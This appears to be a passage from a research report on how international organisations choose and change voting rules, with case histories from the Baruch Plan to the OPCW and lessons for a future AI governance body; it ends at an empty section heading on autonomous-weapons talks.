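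Laboratory subjects know how reliable each ball is as evidence, whereas governments may disagree about how far to trust a test and may hold intelligence they will not share. Officials also have advisers and months to prepare, so they may vote more strategically than students. If so, unanimity would let through more unsafe systems than it did in the laboratory, and results would be closer to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction.

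Researchers can also have AI agents play states and negotiate under different voting rules. Such a simulation can run thousands of times, include far more members than a laboratory can hold, and reveal a loophole in a draft rule before anyone adopts it. It is much weaker evidence of what governments would do, because the agents follow instructions the researcher wrote and may have learned from published accounts of these same experiments. Agents that hold out under unanimity may therefore be repeating a known result. A sound design would at least vary the instructions and the underlying model, and check whether the agents reproduce negotiation outcomes they could not have read about.

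## Statistical comparisons of organisations and governments

Unlike groups in an experiment, which are assigned a voting rule, governments choose the rules of the organisations they establish. In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) recorded these choices for 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, about 80% of those they identified from that period.

### How common each rule is

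| Founding rule | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Majority voting with equal votes | 44% |
| Unanimity (any member can block) | 35% |
| Weighted voting | 18% |
| No rule specified | 3% |

Each organisation has one entry, which records the rule its founders set for ordinary substantive decisions in its highest body. "Majority voting" includes qualified majorities, though most organisations in this category use a simple majority. "Weighted voting" includes bodies like the IMF, where the United States can block some decisions alone, so single-state vetoes are more common than the 35% figure suggests.

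Members rarely exchange one voting system for another after an organisation is founded. However, Gould (2016) coded 219 organisations and found that decision-making by consensus spread abruptly after 1990, reaching more than 40% of them by 2012. One explanation in the paper is that democratic governments value consensus because it lets them strike international bargains out of public view.

The formal rule still matters where members seldom vote. In a working paper on consensus procedures, Payton argues that states bargain in "the shadow of the vote". In the IMF, for example, a consensus on the board means that the supporters hold enough votes to win, so opponents gain little by forcing a vote. Consensus therefore protects a minority less in a body that could vote than in one that could not.

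### Which organisations start with unanimity

Blake and Payton estimated how the probability of each voting rule depends on an organisation's subject and founding members. For an organisation with none of the features in the next table, the probability of unanimity is about 50% with five founders and 25% with 15, the average number. With more than 40 founders, the probability of unanimity is close to zero and the probability of majority voting exceeds 90%.

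| Feature of the organisation | Rule it makes more likely | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with international security | Unanimity | 48 percentage points |
| Economic, but not a bank or commodity body | Unanimity | 36 points |
| Bank or fund | Weighted voting | 76 points |
| Regulates a single commodity, such as oil | Weighted voting | 30 points |
| Has a major power among its founders | Weighted voting | 8 points |

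A security organisation of average size thus has roughly a 73% chance of starting with a unanimity rule. Blake and Payton argue that governments want control where their core interests are at stake. Weighted voting helps attract states whose money or production the organisation needs, since those states can credibly threaten to stay out.

Such a threat can also win unanimity. When bauxite producers founded an association, Australia was the only developed country among them and objected to majority voting because it would have been in the minority. The other founders accepted unanimity to keep Australia in.

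The result for size is harder to reconcile with Posner and Sykes's prediction that groups with more diverse preferences choose higher thresholds. Blake and Payton assume that larger groups have more diverse preferences, but find that they choose lower thresholds. Decision-making costs could explain this if, as Buchanan and Tullock expected, they rise with group size. Size may also be a poor measure of diversity. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, likewise connect members' willingness to give up the veto with the number of members, and also with the range of policies the organisation covers.

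The average level of democracy among the founders made no significant difference in Blake and Payton's data. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) offer a reason in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*. They find that the mix of democracies and autocracies is related to an organisation's design only in general-purpose organisations, not in those set up for a specific task.

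### Do lower thresholds produce more decisions?

The fullest test of how voting rules relate to results covers 15 global and 15 regional organisations from 1980 to 2011. It counts the decisions that each organisation's main intergovernmental body adopted each year. Comparing raw counts would be misleading because the EU Council adopts hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen. The test therefore compares each organisation's output with its own past output. One index uses the previous three years as the baseline, and another uses all earlier years. A score of 1 means that output is unchanged.

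The main explanatory variable is *pooling*, or how far members have replaced national vetoes with majority or weighted voting. An organisation that moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile of pooling would score 0.14 higher on the long-term index. The index uses logarithms, so this does not mean 14% more decisions. For scale, the EU's score rose by 0.04 between 2010 and 2011, which corresponded to about 120 decisions.

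This is modest and fragile support for the theory. The effect stays positive but loses statistical significance if the model omits the adjustment for events that affect all organisations in the same year. It also loses significance without the adjustment for fixed differences between organisations. In the short term, more pooling helped only where members already voted by majority on many matters. In bodies that decided mainly by consensus, such as the Arab Maghreb Union in 1991, the estimated effect of a reform was negative.

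Letting outside groups, such as scientific experts, companies and campaigners, take part in decision-making was associated with more output where pooling was high (a rise of 0.24) and less output where it was lowest (a fall of 0.17). One likely reason is that a single objecting government can make the outsiders' contributions useless.

In *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, Sommerer and Tallberg studied 20 organisations between 1980 and 2015. They found that voting rules had ambiguous effects by themselves, but that disagreement among members reduced output most under unanimity. This fits the spatial model. The record of the UN Security Council also fits it, since the Council's output grew in the 1990s under an unchanged voting rule because the great powers vetoed fewer proposals after the Cold War.

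The number of decisions is also an incomplete measure of success, because a body can adopt more of them by splitting one text into several or by avoiding hard subjects. Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022), in *Who performs better?*, used a survey on 49 organisations to measure their reputation for solving problems and for producing legitimate decisions. Organisations with autonomous secretariats had a better reputation for solving problems. In the 30-organisation analysis, by contrast, giving international officials more authority was associated with fewer decisions in the short term.

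Both results can be true, because officials may solve problems that governments would otherwise have to settle by adopting decisions. But reputation does not measure results either, since respondents may credit a well-known secretariat with successes that had other causes.

### Veto players and national laws

National governments provide more data on veto players, because coalition parties must regularly agree on laws. In the theory, parties between the two most extreme ones on a left-right scale do not make policy harder to change, so the main tests concern the distance between those two.

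Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested veto player theory on 75 significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions that governments in 15 West European countries adopted between 1981 and 1991. He could not place the existing policy on a scale before each law, because one law may touch many subjects. He instead tested the prediction that, whatever the existing policy, governments whose parties stand far apart adopt fewer significant laws on average. They did, even after he controlled for how long each government lasted and how far it differed from its predecessor.

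The effect was small. According to Ganghof, the most divided government adopted on average about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. The result is also not statistically significant without four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of these had been in office for a very long time, which gave them longer to pass laws.

Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They coded more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit and over 200 by the OECD to identify about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy. The reforms come from 13 countries over 20 years, averaging 17.7 per country each year. They took each party's position from its election manifesto.

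Across all governments, the distance between the extreme parties had no significant effect on the number of reforms. But in *minimal winning cabinets*, coalitions in which every party's votes are needed for a majority, an increase in distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile corresponded to 5.6 fewer reforms a year, a fall of about 32%. In other cabinets, the estimated effect was slightly positive and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

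The type of cabinet matters because a veto player is an actor whose agreement is necessary to change policy. An oversized coalition keeps its majority even if one of its parties votes no, so that party may not have a veto. A minority government needs opposition votes, so some veto players sit outside the cabinet. Tsebelis expected all parties in government to act as veto players anyway, because ignoring a partner is politically damaging. The evidence better supports a narrower reading, in which distance matters among actors whose agreement is necessary. When Tsebelis tested each type of cabinet separately, his own results were significant only for minimal winning cabinets, which fits this reading.

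Demand for reform mattered at least as consistently as the obstacles to it. Governments adopted about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank. New governments that differed greatly from their predecessors adopted about 25% more. Adding veto players to a model that already included economic conditions and changes of government improved its fit only a little.

The remaining tests are mixed:

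- *Constraining Ministerial Power* examines unemployment insurance and job protection in 20 rich democracies from 1973 to 2000. A minister's party shaped reforms only where the veto players stood close together.
- *No Irish Need Apply?* (2010) finds that Irish party politics fits the theory poorly. Angelova and colleagues describe its estimate of the effect of distance on significant bills as only marginally negative.
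- Boockmann's study of whether 17 industrial democracies ratified 52 international labour conventions, which Angelova and colleagues also cite, found no support for the theory.

The most distinctive evidence concerns deficits and inflation. A rival theory holds that many decision-makers produce large deficits because they struggle to coordinate on restraint. The spatial model in veto player theory predicts instead that they preserve a country's existing policies, good or bad. Tsebelis cites Franzese's finding that countries with many veto players kept running high deficits if their debts were high, like Italy, and low deficits if their debts were low, like Switzerland. Treisman found a similar pattern in 87 countries, where federal systems preserved low inflation in rich countries and high inflation in developing ones.

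### Why slow bodies may be slow for another reason

All the comparisons of organisations face a *selection problem* because states do not choose their voting rules at random. They tend to insist on a veto where the stakes are high and they expect to disagree, so a body that needs unanimity may be slow because of its subject rather than its voting rule. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers of decisions per 100 proposals.

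| | Unanimity | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy subjects | 60 | 70 |
| Hard subjects | 20 | 30 |
| Average, if 80% of unanimity bodies and 20% of majority bodies handle hard subjects | 28 | 62 |

Unanimity costs ten decisions on either kind of subject, but a comparison of the averages would suggest that it costs 34.

The bias can also run the other way. Small organisations tend to choose unanimity, and a small group may find agreement easier. If 80% of the unanimity bodies in the example handled easy subjects and 80% of the majority bodies handled hard ones, the averages would be 52 for unanimity and 38 for majority. Unanimity would then appear to produce more decisions, even though it reduces them on every subject. The raw figures do not show which bias is larger.

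Another bias arises because governments remove some vetoes. *Equilibrium Veto Players* (Ganghof and Eppner, 2016) examined 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015 and found that governments tended to weaken or abolish restrictive veto institutions, such as strong second chambers, unless the same parties controlled both the government and the institution. The vetoes that survive long enough to enter a dataset may therefore be the ones that caused least trouble, which would make vetoes look less obstructive than they are. This bias should matter less in international bodies, where a member with a veto can usually block the veto's removal.

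The 30-organisation analysis compares each organisation with its own past, which controls for differences that never change, such as subject matter. It does not control for the reasons behind a reform, so it cannot separate the effect of a new voting rule from the effect of governments' new aims. The same doubt applies to Europe's single market, where governments changed both in the same act.

### What a better test would need

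The best comparison comes from a body that changes its voting rule in one policy area but not in a similar one. Suppose each area produces 20 decisions a year under unanimity. After one moves to majority voting, it produces 35 a year, while the other produces 30. The rule change accounts for at most five of the 15 additional decisions, because the other area gained ten without it. The comparison is fair only if the two areas followed similar trends before the reform. Even then, it would mislead if governments chose to reform the area where they were about to agree.

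Researchers would also need to know what members wanted before they voted. The 30-organisation analysis uses members' votes in the UN General Assembly to estimate how much they disagree, which avoids the circular reasoning that Ganghof warns about. But those votes cover many subjects, and two governments that usually vote together may disagree sharply about AI. Written positions from the start of a negotiation would be more relevant, as long as governments were not already exaggerating their demands.

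Lists of adopted texts are also too narrow. A good dataset would include drafts that sponsors withdrew or never submitted because they expected an objection. It would record how far each decision moved policy, since veto player theory concerns the size of changes and unanimity may produce many weak texts. It would also track what members did after each decision, because the extra decisions adopted under majority voting matter less if outvoted states ignore them.

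Even a careful study would have few cases, because organisations rarely replace one voting system with another. Before-and-after comparisons depend mostly on partial changes in a few bodies, and many of those changes were in the EU. EU members share courts, money and decades of cooperation, so an effect found there may not appear in a body that includes rival powers.

### What the numbers suggest for an AI body

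A new AI body with a few founders and a security role would closely resemble the organisations that start with unanimity, so its founders would probably choose unanimity too. This resemblance does not show that unanimity would work well, and the data on founding rules end in 2005, before any AI body existed.

The forecast changes if the body mainly holds shared resources. A body that pooled money or computing capacity would look more like a bank, and a bank of average size has about an 80% chance of starting with weighted voting. A body that regulated advanced chips would look more like a commodity organisation, which is useful only if the largest producers join. Its chance of weighted voting would be about a third. The states that lead in AI could demand extra votes as a condition of joining, as major creditors and producers have done.

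Blake and Payton expect that under weighted voting, members with few votes will have little reason to comply with decisions they oppose, unless the leading states pay or threaten them. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) finds that in institutions that allocate votes by financial contribution, large economies can steer resources towards the partners they prefer. It finds no sign of this in more equal institutions such as the UN. An AI body that shared computing capacity under such a rule might therefore favour its leading members' allies.

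The results for national cabinets suggest looking first at the states whose cooperation the body cannot replace. A few states with de facto vetoes would resemble the parties in a minimal winning cabinet, so the distance between their positions should predict deadlock better than the total number of members does. The 32% figure does not carry over, because rival states do not share a government and a parliamentary majority as coalition parties do. Rival states also have less to lose from failing to agree, so the effect of distance could well be larger among them.

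Counting decisions is also the wrong way to measure the success of a body that approves individual AI systems, because the count would include wrongful approvals. Rules that restrict AI are closer to what existing studies measure, and the evidence gives some reason to expect that majority voting would produce more of them. Governments unwilling to give up their vetoes could instead give the body a more autonomous secretariat, which Panke and colleagues link to a better reputation for solving problems.

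## Attempts to change voting rules in older international bodies

The statistical studies cover few changes to voting rules, so the histories of individual bodies are more informative. They show which states could have stopped a change and why they did or did not.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet veto

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous stages of atomic production in every country and inspect the rest. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech.

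Baruch also wanted reliable punishment for violations, but under the UN Charter a permanent member of the Security Council could veto sanctions against itself. The Australian foreign minister's cable home, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, quotes Baruch's request for an exception on atomic energy, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Baruch stressed that he was not challenging the veto on any other subject. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates received the speech warmly but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

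The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto and to the order of the steps. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, and only after each stage of international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before serious negotiations began. Neither side changed its position in the next six months.

On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The vote did not put the plan into effect, because the commission reported to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had the veto that the plan would have restricted. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's work.

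Soviet leaders had little reason to accept the plan. It would have stopped them from building a bomb and exposed them to punishment by a majority that had just voted ten to none without them. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, they already knew which side of future votes they would be on. They also had an alternative, since their own bomb programme was under way and would produce a successful test in 1949.

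The veto clause may not have decided the outcome, however. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. They might have refused even a plan that left the veto alone. The clause would also have had limited practical value, because punishing a great power could mean war even with a majority vote behind it.

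A treaty on advanced AI could raise the same dispute about which steps come first. A country that is behind in AI might have to accept inspections and majority decisions while the leading country keeps its strongest systems until a later stage.

### Enlarging the Security Council but keeping the veto

The veto that Baruch wanted to limit had replaced a stricter rule in the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, where any member of the Council could block action. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts how the great powers confined the veto to five states at the San Francisco conference in 1945. Many smaller states wanted to weaken it further. Tom Connally, an American delegate, told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they could also say they had torn up the Charter, and he then ripped up his copy of the draft.

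The UN's founders could abandon the League of Nations' unanimity rule because they were writing a new treaty, which no state had to join. They made the new rule very hard to change. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, two-thirds of the General Assembly's members must vote for an amendment, and two-thirds of all UN members must ratify it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. A permanent member can lose the vote in the Assembly and still stop the amendment by not ratifying it.

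In December 1963 the UN General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965) records 97 votes in favour, 11 against and 4 abstentions. Of the permanent members, China voted in favour, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained.

All five permanent members of the Security Council ratified the amendment within two years. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, the Soviet Union ratified it in February 1965, the United Kingdom in June, and China and France in August. The United States ratified it on 31 August, one day before the Assembly's deadline, and the amendment took effect the same day.

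| | Before 31 August 1965 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | 11 | 15 |
| Votes needed | 7 | 9 |
| Members needed to block without a veto | 5 | 7 |
| Elected members whose votes the permanent five need, if they all agree | 2 | 4 |
| Can elected members reach the required number alone? | No, there are six | Yes, there are ten |

The permanent members lost some influence through these changes. It became harder for them to gather enough votes for a resolution, or to defeat one by abstaining with a few allies. In 1973 a resolution passed with no permanent member in favour, which would have been impossible under the old rules.

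But each permanent member kept its veto, and President Johnson gave this as a reason to ratify when he wrote to the Senate. He said the United States had abstained to keep its freedom of action while it studied the proposal. He also pointed out that the UN had grown from 51 members to 114, and its African and Asian membership from 13 to 61. A permanent member that refused to ratify would have had to explain to these states why they should stay underrepresented, which probably mattered to governments competing for influence in the newly independent countries.

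States also disputed who held China's veto, but this did not stop the enlargement because neither Chinese government opposed it. The government in Taipei, which then occupied China's seat, ratified the amendment. The Soviet Union, Hungary and Czechoslovakia called that ratification invalid, but noted that the government in Beijing had said it would not object.

### Why the veto itself has not changed

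Later proposals to reform the UN Security Council went further and have not succeeded. In 1997 the General Assembly's president, Razali Ismail, proposed adding new permanent members in stages. The early stages would have needed two-thirds of the members present and voting, which is easier to reach than two-thirds of all members. Opponents attacked this procedure, and in 1998 the Assembly resolved that any resolution on Council reform would need the votes of two-thirds of all members, which is 129 states today.

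In 2005 the G4 countries (Brazil, Germany, India and Japan) sought permanent seats on the UN Security Council for themselves and for Africa, but never brought their draft resolution to a vote. Formal negotiations among all UN members began in 2009. The United Nations' *Adopting Several Drafts, General Assembly Decides to Immediately Continue Negotiations* reports that on 28 July 2026 the General Assembly again extended them for a year without a vote. India complained that the talks had gone through 17 cycles without a result.

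States without permanent seats also hinder reform. Geo News' *Pakistan calls for abolition of veto power, opposes new permanent UNSC seats* describes the deadlock between the G4 and a group led by Italy and Pakistan, which opposes any new permanent seats. Pakistan wants to abolish or severely restrict the veto, and argues that giving it to more states would worsen deadlock. At the July meeting it also said that negotiators could not start work on a text until positions had converged, while India and Japan wanted a text to make them converge. Because the talks proceed by consensus, a group with the support of less than a third of the Assembly can delay reform long before it reaches the permanent members for ratification.

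The permanent members of the UN Security Council cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts between 1946 and the end of 2025, according to Security Council Report. Vetoes blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. Security Council Report concludes that the veto will probably stay as it is for the foreseeable future, and recommends attaching greater consequences to its use.

In 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted a proposal by Liechtenstein that did not require amending the UN Charter. Under it, the Assembly meets whenever a permanent member of the Security Council casts a veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. China and Russia vetoed a draft on the Middle East on 7 April 2026, and the Assembly debated the veto on 16 April, according to a United Nations University table. By late October the Assembly had held 21 such meetings, according to Geo News' *'Institutional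 paralysis'* (2026).

The debates oblige a permanent member to defend its veto in public, but the vetoed draft remains defeated. The 2024 figures do not show that the debates have made vetoes rarer, although nobody can count the vetoes that governments decided not to cast. A rise in wars that divide the great powers could also hide a small deterrent effect.

### Europe's move to majority voting

The 1957 treaty founding the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, provided that from January 1966 the Council would decide more subjects by qualified majority, including farm policy and trade. Of the six members, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision on a proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes, so blocking it would take six votes, and France would no longer be able to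 do so alone.

President Charles de Gaulle opposed this change and a plan to give the Community its own revenue. From July 1965 French ministers stayed away from the Council. The crisis ended in January 1966 with the *Luxembourg compromise*. The six governments agreed that when very important interests of a member were at stake, they would seek a solution everyone could accept. France added that discussion must then continue until all agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the six recorded their disagreement.

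The other five members did not want to continue without France, so it won a de facto veto by withholding its participation. No article of the treaty changed, but ministers seldom voted for well over a decade afterward because an outvoted government might do the same.

The Luxembourg Compromise protected a government only if the others were willing to respect it. In May 1982 the United Kingdom tried to hold up an increase in farm prices until it got a better deal on its budget contribution. The other governments held a vote and adopted the prices. Denmark and Greece supported the British position by not taking part in the vote, but France voted with the majority.

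In June 1985 the Italian prime minister, Bettino Craxi, called a vote at a European Community summit in Milan on whether to open a conference to revise the Treaty of Rome. Seven governments voted yes, and the United Kingdom, Denmark and Greece voted no. The treaty allowed a simple majority to call a conference, but every member had to agree to and ratify any change. The three opponents could therefore attend the conference and still reject its result.

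The Single European Act introduced majority voting for most of the laws needed to complete the single market. All twelve member states at the time ratified it. The British government disliked majority voting in general, but it wanted the single market and gave up its veto over market rules so that other governments, which it expected to obstruct the market, would lose theirs too.

The act protected governments that expected to lose some votes. Decisions on tax, the free movement of people and workers' rights still required unanimity. An outvoted state could, under certain conditions, keep stricter national standards, for instance to protect health or the environment. In 1988 the governments also agreed to double the funds for poorer regions, which gave countries such as Portugal and Greece a reason to accept stronger competition. This funding resembles the compensation in Maggi and Morelli's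 model.

The threat of exclusion probably helped too. French and German leaders had suggested that a smaller group of states might go ahead without the reluctant ones. That would have left the United Kingdom outside the rules of its largest market, a worse position than being outvoted inside it. In 1965, by contrast, the other states could not do without France.

In the European Union, member governments must agree unanimously to end unanimous voting on the subjects that still require it. The present treaty has a clause for this like the one in the 2003 draft constitution, but it also lets any national parliament block the change within six months. In 2018 and 2019 the Commission proposed using such clauses for parts of foreign policy and for tax, but the governments did not agree.

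A similar clause did work once. The Amsterdam Treaty, signed in 1997, provided that after five years the governments would consider ending unanimity on border and asylum matters. In December 2004 they voted unanimously to move several of these subjects, including border controls and illegal immigration, to majority voting. The governments had committed to taking this decision years before they knew which measures it would affect, and the clause let them keep unanimity for legal immigration, the most sensitive subject.

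Majority voting later became the Union's normal rule for legislation, and the one under which the Council adopted the AI Act.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its negotiators expected the science to change, so they let the parties *adjust* the limits on chemicals already listed, tightening the controls without amending the treaty. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

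Under the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, in the text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, a proposal must reach the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus, but as a last resort they may adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it. The University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that the decision takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary circulates it, unless the decision provides otherwise.

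Under the Montreal Protocol, the states in the two-thirds majority originally also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. The large consumers, most of them rich countries, could therefore together block a decision. In London in 1990, the parties replaced this consumption test. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the amendment requires a majority of the developing countries that have special treatment under the treaty and a majority of the other parties.

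Suppose 100 parties vote, of which 70 are developing countries and 30 are richer. Under the two-thirds rule alone, any 34 parties could block an adjustment. The added test also requires a majority within each group, so 15 of the 30 richer parties can block one. Developing countries would need 35 votes to block one this way, but 34 are already enough under the two-thirds rule. The added test therefore mostly protects the smaller group, though no single state in either group has a veto.

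The 1990 change was part of a bargain. Rich states had caused most of the damage, but growth in countries such as China and India could have undone their cuts. Those countries had not yet joined and wanted help with the cost, so the parties set up a fund at the same London meeting. In return for taking part, developing countries gained money and a stronger voice in later adjustments.

To avoid deadlock, the 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* scheduled a cut in consumption to half the 1986 level. The cut would apply unless two-thirds of the parties present and voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. States that wanted weaker controls therefore had to assemble this majority.

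The parties soon went well beyond that schedule. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main chemicals in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992, in Copenhagen, they brought the date for the most important group forward to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties. The parties reached their adjustments by consensus, without resorting to a vote.

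It is hard to tell how much the possibility of a vote contributed to this. Payton argues that the "shadow of the vote" gives a state that expects to lose a reason to settle. But other conditions were also favourable. A few companies made most of the chemicals, the larger ones were developing substitutes, and the evidence of damage was growing stronger. A state that left would also have faced the treaty's limits on trade with countries outside it. In Maggi and Morelli's terms, states stood to lose little by complying and a lot by defecting.

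An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure. Changing the list of controlled activities would require an amendment, but a qualified majority could lower the compute threshold. However, the treaty would have no equivalent of the substitute chemicals that made tighter limits on ozone-depleting chemicals easier for countries to accept.

### Voting when consensus fails on chemical weapons

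The Chemical Weapons Convention has separate rules for decisions and amendments. Under Article VIII, the conference of all parties should decide matters of substance by consensus as far as possible. If it cannot, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and tries to help the parties reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Under Article XV, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties and fails if any party votes against it.

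These two rules became important after attacks in Syria. A joint body of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, had investigated who was responsible. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint body's mandate in the Security Council, according to The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* (2021). Supporters of the investigations then took the question to a body where Russia had no veto.

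A special session of the OPCW conference, which needs the support of a third of the members, met on 26 and 27 June 2018 after eleven states called for one. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that members adopted the agenda by 98 votes to 9, rejected five amendments, none of which received more than 23 votes, and adopted a British draft decision by 82 votes to 24. McLeish explains in *Chemical weapons* that the decision empowered the OPCW to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria and asked its director-general to propose arrangements for cases elsewhere.

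The draft passed because the convention leaves abstentions out of the count. Of the 106 votes for or against, 77% were in favour, well above the required two-thirds. McLeish counts 26 abstentions and The Trench 27. If abstentions had counted as votes against, the draft would have received about 62% and failed. The 2021 decision to sanction Syria, which passed by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, would also have failed under that rule.

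Russia objected to the use of the voting rule. Kalamanov (2018), the head of its delegation, argued in *On the Results of the Vote on the British Draft Decision* that the convention gave no OPCW body the power to assign blame, and that only an amendment under Article XV could do so. Had the conference accepted this, Russia could have blocked the change with its vote alone. Supporters treated the draft as an ordinary decision within the conference's broad authority to review compliance. The convention lets members vote on whether a question is one of substance or procedure, but it has no similar vote on whether a proposal amounts to an amendment, and in practice the majority settled that question by adopting the draft.

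Both positions have some merit. If every new task needed an amendment, one violator could prevent an organisation from responding to violations its founders had not foreseen. But Article XV offers little protection if a majority can add any power it likes by an ordinary decision, and states may then be less willing to join later treaties with a similar clause.

The outvoted states continued to resist. In October 2018 the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council voted on a budget that included money for the new work. The vote was 27 in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions, so the budget fell one vote short of the required two-thirds of all members. The full conference, which counts only members voting, later adopted it by 99 votes to 27.

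CBW Events, a project that reports on the convention's meetings, describes the June vote as politically damaging. The review conference that November could not agree on a final report, mainly because of the dispute over attribution. The new team still went ahead with its work. In April 2020 it reported on 2017 attacks in the Syrian town of Ltamenah, and a year later it blamed Syria for an attack in Saraqib.

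Russia remains a party to the convention but has lost influence in the organisation. It narrowly lost its Executive Council seat in a 2023 election and failed to regain it in November 2026, when it received 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia (TASS, *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*, 2026). In the same month, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called for the OPCW to identify who had used toxic chemicals in Ukraine, which the United Kingdom blames on Russia. Majority voting allowed investigation despite a great power's opposition, but the British statement describes continuing violations.

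### How the predictions fared

| Attempt | Who could have stopped it | Result | What seems to have decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Soviet Union | Failed | The state to be bound had to consent and could build its own bomb |
| Security Council enlargement, 1963–65 | Each permanent member | Succeeded | All five kept their vetoes |
| Reform of the Security Council veto | Each permanent member | No change by late 2026 | Rival plans, and the need for all five to ratify |
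| Majority voting in Europe, 1966 | France, by boycott | Fell into disuse | The other five would not continue without France |
| Single European Act, 1987 | Each member | Succeeded | Every government wanted the single market, with exceptions |
| New voting test for ozone controls, 1990 | More than a third of those voting | Succeeded | Rich states needed developing countries to join |
| Attribution of chemical attacks, 2018 | More than a third of those voting | Succeeded | Supporters avoided the amendment rule |

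The Security Council and the EU's remaining unanimity clauses fit the prediction that a state can stall reform when the change needs its agreement. The cases also show that veto holders will sometimes agree to a change that costs them influence if it leaves the veto in place. The 2022 rule on Assembly debates fits this pattern.

Majority voting did tend to be adopted for technical subjects before sensitive ones. The Montreal Protocol and the Single European Act both confined it to matters on which governments could accept losing. The chemical weapons vote concerned a far more sensitive matter and met resistance, as Maggi and Morelli's model would predict. The outvoted states stayed in the organisation, though, and resisted mostly through further votes.

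Evidence on timing is mixed. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention wrote its two-thirds rule long before anyone knew it would apply to Syria, and the Amsterdam Treaty scheduled a decision years ahead. But Europe's governments lowered their decision threshold to pass a known programme of some 300 measures. Barberà and Jackson's argument about a single blocked measure applies less well to a long list of measures from which each government expects to gain more than it loses.

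France's boycott contradicts the claim that bodies move from unanimity to majority voting but never back. The Community returned to unanimity in practice in the same month that majority voting was due to expand. Maggi and Morelli's model can explain the episode, because France would not have complied with majority decisions. But their prediction about the direction of change concerned growing organisations, and the Community still had its original six members in 1966.

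Threats to leave worked for the side that was harder to replace. The great powers used such a threat to obtain a veto in 1945, and France used one to keep its veto in 1965. In the 1980s, similar pressure helped persuade the United Kingdom to give up a veto.

### What a handful of cases cannot prove

These cases are famous partly because something dramatic happened. Proposals that governments dropped after a few private conversations leave little record, so the table's four successes in seven attempts can't be used to estimate how often reform succeeds.

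The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the voting rule. The ozone controls and the Baruch Plan differed in their subject, the cost of complying, the number of producers and the trust between the main states. Any of these could explain why one succeeded and the other failed. A closer comparison is within Europe, where some of the same governments rejected majority voting in 1966 and accepted it in 1986. But by then the membership had doubled, de Gaulle was gone and the economy was weaker, so that comparison cannot separate the causes either.

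The cases are also not independent of one another. The United Kingdom, France and the Soviet Union or Russia appear in most of them, and the Security Council's deadlock over Syria led to the vote at the OPCW.

A further problem is that historians identify the deciding condition after they know the result. Knowing that the other five gave way, they can easily conclude that France was irreplaceable. To test this, a researcher would have to measure how much the five depended on France before the boycott, for example from trade and farm payments, and then predict how they would respond. Ganghof raises the same objection to inferring preferences from votes.

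The 1965 enlargement of the UN Security Council shows that a permanent member can ratify an amendment it voted against, and the Montreal Protocol shows that states can agree in advance to let a majority tighten their obligations. Neither case involved an international body that could deny a great power or its companies permission for a specific activity. The Baruch Plan would have created a body with close to that power, but it never came into force.

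## Consensus in the talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

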